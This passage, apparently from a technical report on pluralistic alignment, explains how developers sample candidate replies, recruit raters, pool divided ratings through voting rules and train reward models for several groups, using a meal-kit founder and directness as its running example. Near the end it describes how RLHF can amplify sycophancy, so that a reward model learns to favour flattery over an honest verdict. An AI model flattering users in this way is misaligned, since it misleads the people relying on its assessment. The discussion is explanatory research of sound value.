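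Developers usually generate candidate replies by sampling independently from a model, so few comparisons include a style the model rarely uses. If a model hints in 5% of its replies to the meal-kit founder, only 9.5% of pairs will contain one hint and one direct reply, and about 81% of sets of four will contain no hint. In the Meta study, neither more random sampling nor drawing replies from many models reliably widened the range of values.

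The researchers' remedy is negatively correlated sampling, in which having one kind of reply in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. They asked one model to write four replies at once "that represent diverse values". The model has its earlier replies in its context as it writes the next, so it can avoid repeating them. The share of sets with at least one reply expressing traditional values rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one expressing survival values rose from 30% to 53%.

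To test whether this helps training, they generated replies to PRISM's prompts in three ways and had a GPT-4o judge choose the reply that best expressed a given value. They then trained models on those choices and measured how often the trained model expressed the value more strongly than the original. These are the results for the smaller of two Llama models after direct preference optimisation, where 50% would mean no change:

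| Value that the judge favoured | Independent replies, one model | Independent replies, 21 models | Negatively correlated replies, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

The judge applied the same preference in every column, so the differences come from the candidate replies. This is strong evidence that ordinary sampling can hide a preference even when the rater is perfectly consistent. The evidence that real users would be happier with the result is weaker, because the same judge supplied the training labels and scored the outcome. The technique also has limits, since none of the three datasets moved the smaller model towards survival values when the researchers put ten examples in its prompt instead of training it.

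### Comparison sets for directness

Asking a model for replies that express different values won't necessarily produce replies that differ in directness, since they could all be blunt. A developer who wants to study directness has to vary it deliberately. One way is to fix the verdict, such as "the plan loses six dollars on every box", then have a model write one reply that states it and another that implies it. Every comparison set should contain both kinds of reply, with the same facts and recommendations.

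The two replies should also match in length, warmth and formality. For example, Miehle and colleagues' Spanish participants would have appeared to dislike directness if the direct replies had always been shorter. Where matching is impractical, the developer can write a short and a long version of each reply and estimate the effects of directness and length separately.

Other readers should then say what each reply implies about the plan. If most readers of the hint think the plan is sound, the two replies don't convey the same verdict, and raters who prefer the hint may just prefer good news. These readers need to come from each group, because a hint that is clear in one language or community may be obscure in another.

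Comparing replies in pairs can favour one reply even when the pair is well matched. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* cites earlier work suggesting that pairwise comparisons tend to reward assertive replies. Having some raters score each reply on its own would show whether the format affects the result. Replies made to contrast with each other can also sound artificial, so it makes sense to keep some ordinary ones. Community Alignment, for example, includes a default reply in the first set of each conversation.

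### Costs and choices of groups

HUMAINE's participants earned £9 an hour and took about 15 minutes per comparison, so each comparison cost about £2.25. At that rate, having ten people from each of eight groups judge 1,000 pairs would cost £180,000. Judging two finished replies should cost less, because it should take less time than holding a conversation, as HUMAINE's participants did. Community Alignment's raters earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education.

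Funding doesn't guarantee that a study can fill its quotas. Community Alignment sought raters who resembled each country's users of generative AI, but 69% of its Indian raters were men, and people over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call. A second round of recruitment made it possible to build subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but these included only 2,215 of the 3,603 raters, and the project gave up on balancing education.

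Language was part of the reason. Two-thirds of the comparisons were in languages other than English, but raters had to read the instructions and explain their choices in English. This excludes people who speak only Hindi or Portuguese. It may also affect the raters who remain, since the Thai employees in Sanchez-Burks and colleagues' study described themselves differently in English than in Thai. Translating the instructions would help. Translated replies also need checking, because a translator who adds a customary apology or softens a verb changes how direct the reply is.

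Detailed records also put raters' privacy at risk. PRISM has only one participant born in Brazil, so a country of birth combined with an age and a religion could easily identify someone. Sana and colleagues recommend strong governance of such data and let raters decline to state a trait without breaking the quotas. A developer can also publish broad regions instead of countries, though region is a cruder proxy than country.

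Someone still has to decide which groups deserve a quota. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, make that choice explicit for projects in which people label some comparisons and a language model guesses the rest. Their method sends the next question to a person according to roughly

priority = expected error in the guess × weight of the person's group × bonus for being poorly represented

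In the main experiments, a designated group counts double. The bonus gives a question about someone whose preferences the labels represent with a score of 0.6 about four times the weight of a question about someone with a score of 0.9. Training on guesses alone predicted preferences less well than training on true labels alone, and replacing 20% of the guesses with true labels closed 75% to 86% of that gap. But the people were fictional profiles with synthetic preferences, so the method could save fewer true labels with real raters.

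For directness, the most useful way to group raters may be by the replies they prefer rather than by culture. A developer could show each recruit a dozen matched pairs and set quotas for people who mostly choose direct replies and people who mostly choose hints. No census records how many users belong to each group, so the developer would first need a representative survey.

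## Theory of combining divided ratings

Even carefully chosen raters will disagree. A developer who fits one reward model to all their ratings resolves the disagreement by a particular rule, usually without having chosen it. Theorists have identified that rule and worked out how badly it can serve the raters.

### What a pooled reward estimates

When raters compare only two replies, the gap between the replies' pooled rewards reflects the share of comparisons each one wins, so a reply that wins 60% scores 0.41 higher than the other. With three or more replies, a single set of scores usually can't reproduce the shares for every pair. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the scores then rank replies by Borda count, which is the probability that a random rater prefers a reply to another candidate, averaged over the candidates. The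 result holds for any hidden context, which is anything that affects the ratings but isn't an input to the reward model, such as a rater's group.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, prove that if two replies face the same opponents, the one with the higher score after training also has the higher average win rate. Training stops adjusting a reply's score when its predicted average win rate equals its actual one, and against the same opponents a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate. The proof assumes unlimited ratings and a reward model that can give each reply any score.

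Borda count, a voting rule, tends to favour options that few people object to. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) illustrates this with summaries. A third of its hypothetical users get a reward of 4 from a long summary, 1 from a medium one and 0 from a short one. Another third have the opposite tastes, and the rest get 1 from a medium summary and 0 from the others. Long and short summaries each average 1.33 and medium ones average 1, but the medium summary has the highest Borda count.

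The medium summary wins only 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the others, but the choice of reward can still greatly change how often the trained model writes it. If the starting model writes all three equally often and β is 0.1, training on the pooled reward produces medium summaries 36% of the time, whereas training on the average reward would produce them less than 2% of the time. For the meal-kit founder, the equivalent might be "The finances need some attention", which is too vague for people who want the verdict and too blunt for people who want a hint.

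The ranking also depends on which replies the raters saw. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, raising a third reply's share of the candidates from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, although the raters' preferences stay the same. Language models often produce many paraphrases of the same answer, which has much the same effect as raising that answer's share. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to replies with many near-copies. The developer still has to define a near-copy, and a measure based on topic could treat the direct and hinting replies to the founder as near-copies.

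Many developers also replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training. In the two-group example, a panel of three randomly chosen raters would favour the direct reply about 65% of the time, and a panel of 25 about 85% of the time. Larger panels would therefore make the dissent harder to see in the training data.

### Lost intensity

A Borda count doesn't record how much anyone cares. Suppose that 60% of users gain 1 unit of benefit from getting the direct reply instead of the hint, and the other 40% lose 3 units. If everyone always picks the reply that suits them, the direct reply wins 60% of comparisons, and the trained policy is almost always direct, as in the two-group example. But the average benefit of directness is

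0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6

so users as a whole would be better off with the hint.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their ratings makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money.

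In disagreements about directness, the people with the most at stake could be on either side. A founder who misses the hint about investors might lose their savings, while one who understands both replies might only find the blunt one unpleasant. But blunt criticism could lead an anxious student to drop a course.

Inconsistent choices give some information about how strongly people feel, because people waver more when they care less. Raters who never waver therefore provide less information about average benefit. If everyone chose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with these benefits as rewards, the people who gain 1 unit would pick the direct reply 73% of the time and those who lose 3 would pick it 5% of the time. The direct reply would win 46% of all comparisons, so the pooled reward would correctly favour the hint.

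Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the pooled reward ranks replies by average benefit if individual tastes vary around the average in the same way for every reply. That assumption fails if people differ widely over the blunt reply while nearly everyone finds the hint tolerable. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone.

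*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes measuring how long raters take to choose. It uses the drift diffusion model from psychology, in which stronger preferences lead to faster decisions, and shows that under this model response times can reveal the average preference of anonymous raters. But hints take effort to interpret, and people read more slowly in a second language, so a slow choice between a hint and a direct reply doesn't necessarily mean that the rater has a weak preference.

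### Why rater identifiers matter

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) notes that a Bradley–Terry model can express disagreement only by shrinking the reward gap. The model therefore treats groups A and B as if every rater in both groups picked the direct reply with 60% probability.

To distinguish the two, a developer needs at least two judgements from the same person. Suppose that each rater compares a direct reply with a hint for two different business plans whose flaws are equally serious. If a person's two choices are independent given their group, the probability of choosing the same style both times is

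- 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 if everyone has the same 60% tendency
- 0.6 × (0.8² + 0.2²) + 0.4 × (0.3² + 0.7²) = 0.64 with groups A and B.

With 200 raters, this 12-point difference is more than three times its standard error, but even a million raters couldn't reveal it if each judged only one pair. The developer should randomize whether the direct reply appears first, because otherwise a rater who always clicks on the first reply would appear to have a consistent taste in style.

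Two judgements per person show how much people's tendencies vary, but they don't identify the groups. If half the raters chose the direct reply 84% of the time and the other half chose it 36% of the time, the pooled share would still be 60%, and a person's two choices would still match about 64% of the time. More judgements per person narrow the possibilities, and *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) studies how much a few comparisons per person can reveal about the spread of preferences.

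Choices among three replies provide information that pairwise comparisons don't. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues, 2026) proves that several common measures of disagreement, including one of how divisive an option is, require knowing which of three options people rank first. Asking raters to choose among a direct reply, a hint and something in between would also show whether the compromise is anyone's favourite.

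Rater identifiers also help with lost intensity. Shirali and colleagues prove that a developer can't learn the average reward from anonymous comparisons, but can partly correct for this when each rating is paired with another by the same person. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) calculates how often each person must repeat a comparison to rank options correctly by average benefit. The maximum number of repeats grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average benefit between two options. With one of the paper's methods, the average number needed doesn't grow as Δ shrinks.

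These results assume that each repetition is an independent draw. Someone who sees the same two replies again will probably remember their earlier answer, so a developer would have to use different pairs meant to be equivalent, which they may not exactly be. Existing data also contain few repetitions. Aiyer and Shao note that a 2024 dataset from the chatbot-ranking site LM Arena had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

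### How much benefit pooling can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss from learning by comparisons. They assume that each reply gives each person a benefit between 0 and 1, and that individuals choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with the gap in benefit multiplied by c, a measure of how consistently people choose the reply that is better for them. The distortion of a training method is the worst-case value, across all possible populations, of

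best achievable average benefit / average benefit of the trained policy

so a distortion of 1 would be perfect. With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (c/2) × (1 + e^(−c)) / (1 − e^(−c))

even with unlimited raters. For a pooled reward without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, Gölz and colleagues prove that distortion is at most D². It can always exceed D, and for large c it grows at least in proportion to c.

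| c | How often people choose a reply that is better by the full scale | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee (D) | Upper limit for a pooled reward (D²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

The lower limit comes from an extreme population. A small minority gets a benefit of 1 from one reply and nothing from the others, while everyone else gets a tiny benefit from every reply except that one. With the right group sizes, every reply wins half of its comparisons, so the data can't show which one benefits the minority.

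Preferences about directness may be much less awkward than this. In the two-group example, if every member of a group has the same tastes and everyone chooses equally consistently, the direct reply's average advantage is proportional to

0.6 × ln(0.8/0.2) + 0.4 × ln(0.3/0.7) = 0.49

which is positive. The pooled reward therefore chooses the style with the higher average benefit. The smaller group still loses, but no single style would do better on average.

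Limiting how far the policy can drift from the starting model can make the worst-case distortion far worse. Gölz and colleagues construct an example in which most comparisons involve a reply that the starting model hardly ever writes. Fitting those comparisons makes the reward model rank the other two replies less accurately, and those two are the only ones the policy can use much. The distortion grows exponentially with c.

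In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace this exponential growth to the mismatch between the replies that raters compare and those that the starting model writes. Without that mismatch, a pooled reward with its extreme values capped comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee. A study of directness therefore faces a trade-off. If the model hints 5% of the time and half of the replies in the comparison sets are hints, the data can show whether raters like hints, but hints are ten times as common in the data as in the model's own replies. In the main case that Oko and colleagues analyse, the bound grows only with the logarithm of such a ratio, so a tenfold mismatch is probably acceptable.

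Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lowest possible distortion, D, with or without a limit on drift. It looks for a policy that no other policy can beat on average when raters compare their replies, rather than scoring each reply. If raters prefer reply 1 to reply 2, reply 2 to reply 3, and reply 3 to reply 1, it mixes the three. But when one reply beats every other, it always chooses that reply unless a limit on drift prevents it. In the two-group example, it would always be direct, so better average guarantees don't necessarily help a minority.

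All these limits apply to a policy that treats everyone alike. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) proves that one policy, given each user's group memberships, can achieve the same guarantee for every group at once, even when the groups overlap. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees and one simulated comparison per person, the average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning without groups.

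The improvement depends on whether group membership predicts raters' tastes. Brodkey and colleagues prove that distortion for a group approaches 1 when nearly all its members share a favourite reply, but that the worst-case guarantee can't improve when group membership is uninformative. Since cultural zone explained only about 5% of the differences between raters in the safety datasets, cultural groups may be closer to the uninformative case.

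### Voting rules and strategic raters

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, a 2024 position paper by Conitzer and colleagues, argues that developers should use social choice theory, the study of how groups combine individual preferences, to decide whom to ask for feedback, what kind to collect and how to combine it. The Borda result strengthens this case, because developers who train on pooled ratings are already using a voting rule. Developers can use the theory to find out which properties a rule has, but they still have to decide which ones matter.

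One such property is whether people can gain by misreporting their preferences, as they can under Borda count. Suppose that raters compare a direct reply, a hint and a compromise. Group A makes up 60% of the pool and ranks them in the order direct, compromise, hint. Group B has the opposite order, and everyone chooses consistently. If all raters are honest, the direct reply wins 60% of its comparisons, the compromise 50% and the hint 40%. If the members of group B pretend to like the compromise best, it wins 70% and comes first, and they prefer that result to a win for the direct reply. Group A can return the direct reply to first place by pretending to like the compromise least.

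Dishonest raters can also manipulate methods designed for diverse raters. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves this for two such methods, including one that maximises the benefit of the worst-off raters. For the other, it shows that a single dishonest rater can, in the worst case, make the policy almost worthless. In practice, paid raters usually have little reason to manipulate an assistant they may never use, and they don't know how others will vote. Users who rate their own assistant's replies have more to gain, particularly if they organise.

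A random dictatorship picks one rater at random and follows that person's preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses it as the main example of a strategyproof method, meaning one in which raters can't gain by misreporting their preferences. If a developer drew a new rater from the two-group pool for every reply, the assistant would be direct 60% of the time. Group B's tastes would have some influence, but the style of each reply wouldn't depend on what the user wanted. The chance that a user got their preferred style would fall from 60% under an always-direct policy to 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). The assistant's manner would also be unpredictable.

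### Which disagreements deserve accommodation

A voting rule cannot determine which disagreements a developer should respect. Coyne links that question to the raters' role. If raters extend the designers' judgement, a dissenting vote is probably a mistake, and the majority label is good enough. The same can be true when they provide evidence about a fact, since a majority is often more reliable than one person. But when raters provide evidence about what a community likes, a 60/40 split shows how its preferences are divided, and a majority label would discard that information.

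If raters have the authority to decide, the developer has to ask what would be fair. Coyne treats majority rule as a reasonable starting point, especially when people vote on many issues and those who lose one vote can win others. That defence works poorly for directness, because the same question comes up in nearly every conversation and group B would lose every time. Coyne also argues that raters have this authority only if they are a random or representative selection of the population and the developer agrees to accept their decisions. By this standard, contractors recruited wherever wages are low don't have the authority to decide, because they aren't selected to represent the population.

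The wording of the task affects which role raters think they have. Raters who are asked which reply best fits company policy have to stand in for the designers, while those asked how the system should behave can decide for themselves. If the instructions ask only for the "better" reply, some raters may judge by their own taste and others by what they think most founders would want. Groups could then disagree in their ratings even if their members would like the same reply for themselves.

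Some ratings may not express a preference at all. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) distinguish genuine preferences from answers people give without having an opinion, preferences they construct on the spot, and artefacts of how the question is set up. They recommend checking whether people give the same answer on another day, with different wording and with the replies in a different order. When they removed the least consistent raters from the data they studied, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Some of those changes could result from having fewer raters per prompt.

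Developers should be careful when applying such tests to directness. In the two-group example, 68% of group A but only 58% of group B would choose the same style twice. Dropping everyone who switched would raise the direct reply's share from 60% to about 66%, even though group B's weaker preferences are just as real. Giving inconsistent raters more pairs to judge and estimating how strongly each leans would be safer.

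Raters can also be consistent while answering different questions. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. If this explains why group A chooses the direct reply and group B the hint, the developer should ask a clearer question before building separate reward models.

A forced choice can make disagreements look more serious than they are. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysian participants judged whether each of three replies to a prompt was acceptable, with three participants per prompt. At least two replies had majority support for 79% of the prompts, which shows that people who would pick different favourites often find the same replies acceptable. It doesn't show that the replies appealed to different cultural groups, because participants accepted 65% of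 all replies, and random acceptances at that rate would produce a figure of about 80%. Giving group B the direct reply does little harm if most of them consider it acceptable, but the developer has a much stronger reason to accommodate them if many find it humiliating.

### Wording can vary, but the verdict can't

The case for accommodating raters' preferences is strongest when raters differ only in how they like to hear the same message. But if a rater prefers to hear that a loss-making plan is sound, that preference gives the developer no reason to let the assistant say so.

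Wording can be hard to separate from the verdict. "This plan will fail" is a stronger claim than "each box loses six dollars", since the founder might be able to raise the price. Replacing "will fail" with "needs work" changes the forecast as well as the tone. Matched replies should therefore state the same facts and present the problem as equally serious.

Even then, a softer reply can hide the verdict from the person who needs it, as the "Good job!" note did in Sanchez-Burks and colleagues' study. People who prefer hints may still misread them. If one community reads "investors will ask how each box makes money" as a serious warning and another reads it as routine advice, the sentence softens the criticism acceptably for the first community but misleads the second.

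Pooling ratings does little to prevent this problem. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues that when raters reward replies that match a user's premise, the reward model can learn that agreement is good in general. If gentle replies also tend to be more favourable, rewarding them could have a similar effect.

Agreement between the groups doesn't guarantee that the reward model will reflect their preference either. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model can rank one reply below another even when every rater prefers the first. The model uses the same parameters for all its scores, so fitting the many other comparisons can outweigh a unanimous one. The proof concerns simple linear models and specially constructed cases, though later work extends it to richer models. So in principle, everyone in groups A and B could prefer an honest hint to flattery, and the reward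 model trained on their ratings could still favour flattery.

Checking the verdict separately is therefore safer. A developer could first reject any reply from which typical readers draw the wrong conclusion about the plan, and use preference ratings only to choose among the rest. Some hints that group B likes would fail this test, and the assistant would have to give that group a gentle but explicit reply instead. A founder who wants only encouragement can still ask for it, because they would then know that the answer isn't an assessment.

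## Training experiments with reward models for several groups

Even after a developer rules out replies that mislead people about the verdict, raters may still disagree about the best wording among the rest. A pooled reward hides who disagrees, so researchers have designed reward models that keep more of this information. The five main designs differ in the data they need about raters and in what they output.

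| Design | Data needed | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of rewards | Comparisons, ideally with several votes on each pair | An average score and a spread for each reply |
| Hidden user variable | Several choices by each person | A score for each reply that depends on the person's earlier choices |
| Shared prototypes | Several choices by each person | A few standard sets of scores, mixed in different proportions for each person |
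| Calibrated set | Several votes on each pair, from raters who can be anonymous | Several scores for each reply, with a weight for each score |
| Community models | Each rater's community | A score for each reply in each community |

### A range of rewards for each reply

Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional preference learning, from 2023, replaces a reply's single score with a distribution of scores. In a common version, the model gives each reply an average m and a standard deviation s, and predicts that

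P(a rater prefers reply 1) = Φ((m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z. The loss is the average of −log(the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice), so training rewards accurate predictions. A reply that some people love and others hate should end up with a large s.

Comparisons can't determine the size of the spread, however. Fang and colleagues show that multiplying every average and every standard deviation by the same number leaves all the predictions unchanged. Their 2026 method labels each reply by whether its quality meets a low threshold and whether it meets a high one, and adds a second term to the loss for predicting these labels.

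Suppose the bars are at −1 and 1 on the reward scale. If 80% of people think the direct reply to the meal-kit founder clears the low bar and 50% think it clears the high one, its average reward must be 1.0 and its standard deviation 2.4. If 90% think the hint clears the low bar and 25% the high one, its average is 0.3 and its standard deviation 1.0. The formula then predicts that the direct reply will win about 60% of comparisons, as in the two-group example. The direct reply's larger standard deviation shows that opinions of it vary more.

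Fang and colleagues trained Llama models on four datasets with several votes per pair. The votes came from people in three datasets and from reward models in the fourth, PersonalLLM. A standard Bradley–Terry model with 3 billion parameters, trained on HelpSteer3, one of the human datasets, picked the better reply in 79.4% of the pairs in RewardBench, a general test of reward models. Adding a spread without the extra labels gave 78.7%, and adding the labels gave between 79.9% and 83.8%.

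This is weak evidence that the method represents disagreement better. The labels came from another reward model or from a DeepSeek model acting as a judge, so the labelled versions had information about quality that the baselines lacked. Each reply's labels also came from a single score, which can't show that people disagree about the reply. On a separate test of human preferences, the labelled versions trained on HelpSteer3 gained at most about two points, and one trained on MultiPref did slightly worse than the standard model (58.2% against 59.3%).

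A developer can choose more cautiously by scoring each reply at a low percentile of its distribution instead of at its average. When Fang and colleagues used their models to pick the best of several replies, the picks made at lower percentiles scored higher on a separate reward model. In the example above, the direct reply has the higher average, but the hint scores higher at any percentile below about the 30th. The developer has to choose the percentile, because the distribution doesn't determine it.

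It also doesn't identify the people who disagree. The formula treats a rater's opinions of the two replies as independent, so it can't represent that people who dislike the direct reply are more likely to like the hint.

### Rewards that depend on the user

Two methods from 2024 use each person's own choices. In variational preference learning, by Poddar and colleagues, an encoder network reads a few of a person's past comparisons and summarises them as a short list of numbers, z. The reward model then scores a reply using both the text and z. Nobody labels z in advance, so the model learns during training which differences between people help predict their choices.

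The loss has the form used for variational autoencoders, networks that learn compressed descriptions of data:

loss = error in predicting the person's choices + λ × (divergence of z's distribution from a standard bell curve)

The encoder gives a range of plausible values for z instead of a single value, and the second term penalizes it for describing a person in more detail than a few choices justify.

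In the two-group example, a developer can learn a lot about a new user's group from a few choices. Before seeing any, the developer would give the user a 40% chance of belonging to group B. One choice of a hint raises this to 70%, and three in a row raise it to 97%. If the groups instead chose the direct reply 69% and 47% of the time, the weaker difference based on the safety datasets, three hints would raise the chance from 40% to only 77%. The method doesn't require anyone's nationality, but it requires more choices from each person when the groups' preferences are closer.

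PAL, by Chen and colleagues, assumes that people's tastes are mixtures of a few shared prototypes. In simplified form,

a person's reward for a reply = w₁ × (prototype 1's reward) + w₂ × (prototype 2's reward) + …

where the weights are positive and add up to one. Training fits both the prototypes and each person's weights to the comparisons. Suppose one prototype puts the direct reply 2 points ahead and the other puts the hint 1 point ahead. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone with a weight of 0.8 on the first prototype would choose the direct reply 80% of the time, and someone with a weight of 0.05 would choose it 30% of the time. For a newcomer, the developer has to estimate only the weights, which takes far fewer ratings than training a new reward model. But with these two prototypes, nobody could prefer the direct reply more than 88% of the time, so the method would misjudge a person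 with stronger tastes.

Poddar and colleagues reported more accurate rewards than those from models that ignore the user, and Chen and colleagues reported accuracy competitive with strong baselines. These results provide little evidence about cultural differences in directness. As *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* points out, the tests relied largely on synthetic preferences or on choices between images. Variational preference learning was tested partly on Pets, a benchmark with simulated users, and PAL was tested partly on Pick-a-Pic, a collection of people's choices between AI-generated pictures. The results were also averaged over all users, which can hide poor performance for a particular population.

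Researchers have continued to work on hidden user variables, for example in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning* (2026). Others have since turned to methods that need less information about each person and have tested them on human ratings of text.

### Sets of reward models that match the vote

A developer may have several votes on each pair of replies but no record of who cast them. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train a set of reward models for this situation. Each model has a weight, and the weights add up to one. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair, the total weight of the models that favour one reply equals the share of raters who prefer it.

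In the two-group example, a model that favours the direct reply, weighted 0.6, and a model that favours the hint, weighted 0.4, would together match the vote exactly. These models don't correspond to groups A and B, though, because group B cast a fifth of the votes for the direct reply and group A cast 30% of the votes for the hint. The method doesn't try to recover the actual groups, since they can't be identified from anonymous votes.

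Training adds one model at a time. The first model learns from the share of votes each reply received. Each later one learns from the remaining error:

error = share of raters who prefer a reply − total weight of the current models that favour it

If the first model favours the direct reply and has all the weight, the error for that reply is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, which pushes the second model towards the hint. After adding a model, the researchers recalculate all the weights to minimise the average squared error.

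They built sets of eight models for each of four datasets. The ratings in MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and a collection of Reddit summaries came from people, while those in PersonalLLM again came from simulated raters. On prompts held out from training, two to four models were enough to beat the best possible single model that always sides with the majority, and the gains tapered off at about six models.

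The baseline is easy to beat because it always predicts that every rater will choose the majority's answer. For a pair that splits raters 60/40, that prediction has a squared error of 0.16, while an ordinary Bradley–Terry model that predicted 60% would have no error. So the result doesn't show that a set of models predicts votes better than a single probabilistic model. The advantage of a set is that each model has its own consistent ranking, which a developer can use to train a separate policy.

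Halpern and colleagues had the models in each set score 100 new replies to each of 50 prompts. The models' rankings differed considerably, though least in the set trained on Reddit summaries. Some of this disagreement could come from fitting random error in the votes, since most pairs had only a few raters. Nobody has checked whether the models differ in how much they reward directness.

A calibrated set could also include a model with extreme views. The researchers prove that a developer can remove outliers with a limited loss of calibration, but the guarantee is weak when raters are very divided. In MultiPref, the average majority was 63%, so even the best single model would disagree with raters at least 37% of the time. At that level of disagreement, the theorem allows outliers to hold more than half of the total weight.

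### Reward models for seven countries

Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization (SCPO) trains a separate reward model for each named community. It starts from a "global" reward model, which other developers had trained on general preference data, and fine-tunes it on one country's ratings. Oh and colleagues introduced SCPO in 2026 and tested it on PRISM ratings from Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. The ratings reflect disagreement among real people, although all the conversations were in English.

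First, SCPO discards most of the pairs on which the global model already agrees with the rater. It then gives each remaining pair the weight

weight = e^((R₁ − R₂)/T), or 1 if that is smaller

where R₁ is the global model's reward for the reply that the rater preferred, R₂ is its reward for the rejected reply, and T is a setting close to 1. The loss is the usual Bradley–Terry loss multiplied by this weight. If a rater prefers the hint but the global model puts the direct reply 0.41 ahead, the pair has a weight of about 0.67. If the global model puts the direct reply 3 points ahead, the weight is only 0.05.

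The researchers reason that a choice far from the global consensus is more likely to be a mistake or an extreme opinion. Some of the most divergent replies in PRISM did contain stray computer code or crude language. But the rule gives a community the least influence where it disagrees most with everyone else. When asked whether rich people control the government, one model replied that this was a complex topic, and another that certain wealthy individuals have significant influence. A South African rater preferred the first, less direct reply, and SCPO gave that choice a weight of 0.25.

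The results, averaged over three training runs, show how often each reward model agreed with raters from the same country:

| Starting model and test | Global model | Fine-tuning on all the country's ratings | SCPO, weights only | SCPO, filter and weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, seven-country average | 58.6% | 62.1% | 61.1% | 62.7% |
| OpenAssistant, Mexico | 51.6% | 60.9% | 56.8% | 67.7% |
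| Tülu 3, seven-country average | 62.6% | 62.9% | 63.0% | 61.4% |
| Tülu 3, Mexico | 51.6% | 52.2% | 52.7% | 53.0% |

The largest reported gain, 7 points, was on the Mexican test set with OpenAssistant, the smaller and older of the two models. The published percentages imply that this test set had only 122 pairs, so the gain amounts to about eight pairs. Tuning SCPO's settings raised the OpenAssistant average to 63.4%, only 1.3 points above ordinary fine-tuning. With Tülu 3, even the best version gained almost nothing on average.

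SCPO does better at reducing the amount of data needed. In a separate comparison with OpenAssistant, keeping 58% of the pairs with SCPO's filter gave an average accuracy of 63.7%, compared with 60.3% when the same number were kept at random. Using the filter without the weights reduced accuracy to 46.9%, because a model trained only on disagreements with the global model learns to contradict it.

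Overall accuracy can also hide whether a model has learned anything distinctive about a country. With OpenAssistant, the researchers separately tested the pairs on which local raters disagreed with the global model. Ordinary fine-tuning got 27% of these right, SCPO with weights alone got 18%, and SCPO with both steps got 41%. The researchers caution that a very high score could mean the model has overfitted to unusual opinions. Still, these pairs matter most for a community that prefers a different level of directness.

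The researchers found that the choices with the highest weights often concerned tone, style or depth of explanation. They based this on reading examples and didn't measure directness. They also warn that a model for a whole country can hide the views of minorities within it, which is a serious problem for directness if differences within countries are as large as the surveys suggest.

### From several scores to one reply

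A reward model that represents disagreement doesn't determine how the assistant should handle it. Suppose a developer has perfect reward models for groups A and B. One scores the direct reply 1.39 points above the hint, and the other scores the hint 0.85 points above the direct reply. The developer could still train the assistant to follow the weighted average and always be direct, to look for a compromise, or to give each user the style their group prefers.

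Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this about their own method and suggest that a developer with a calibrated set of models could show users several answers or combine them into one, let users choose a model that matches their taste, or pick a model at random in proportion to its weight. They also note that a neutral answer or a refusal may be better on very contested questions. Several answers might help someone looking for ways to begin a difficult letter, but a founder asking about a business plan probably wants a single assessment.

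### Describing the user in a prompt

An alternative that needs fewer resources is to keep one reward model and describe the user in its prompt. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tried this with open reward models, mostly using data from 2024. The prompts contained a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of a group, or a survey question with an answer that revealed the person's group. Elle then compared the models' scores for survey answers with the answers that members of each group had chosen.

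Descriptions of the user had very small effects, and for most groups the models matched the group's opinions better without them. Without descriptions, seven models tended to rank groups in a similar order of agreement, with an average correlation of 0.67. They matched the opinions of people from the American South and people with less formal education especially well. The small effects of the descriptions aren't surprising, because these were small models by current standards and most reward models learn to score answers without seeing a description of the user.

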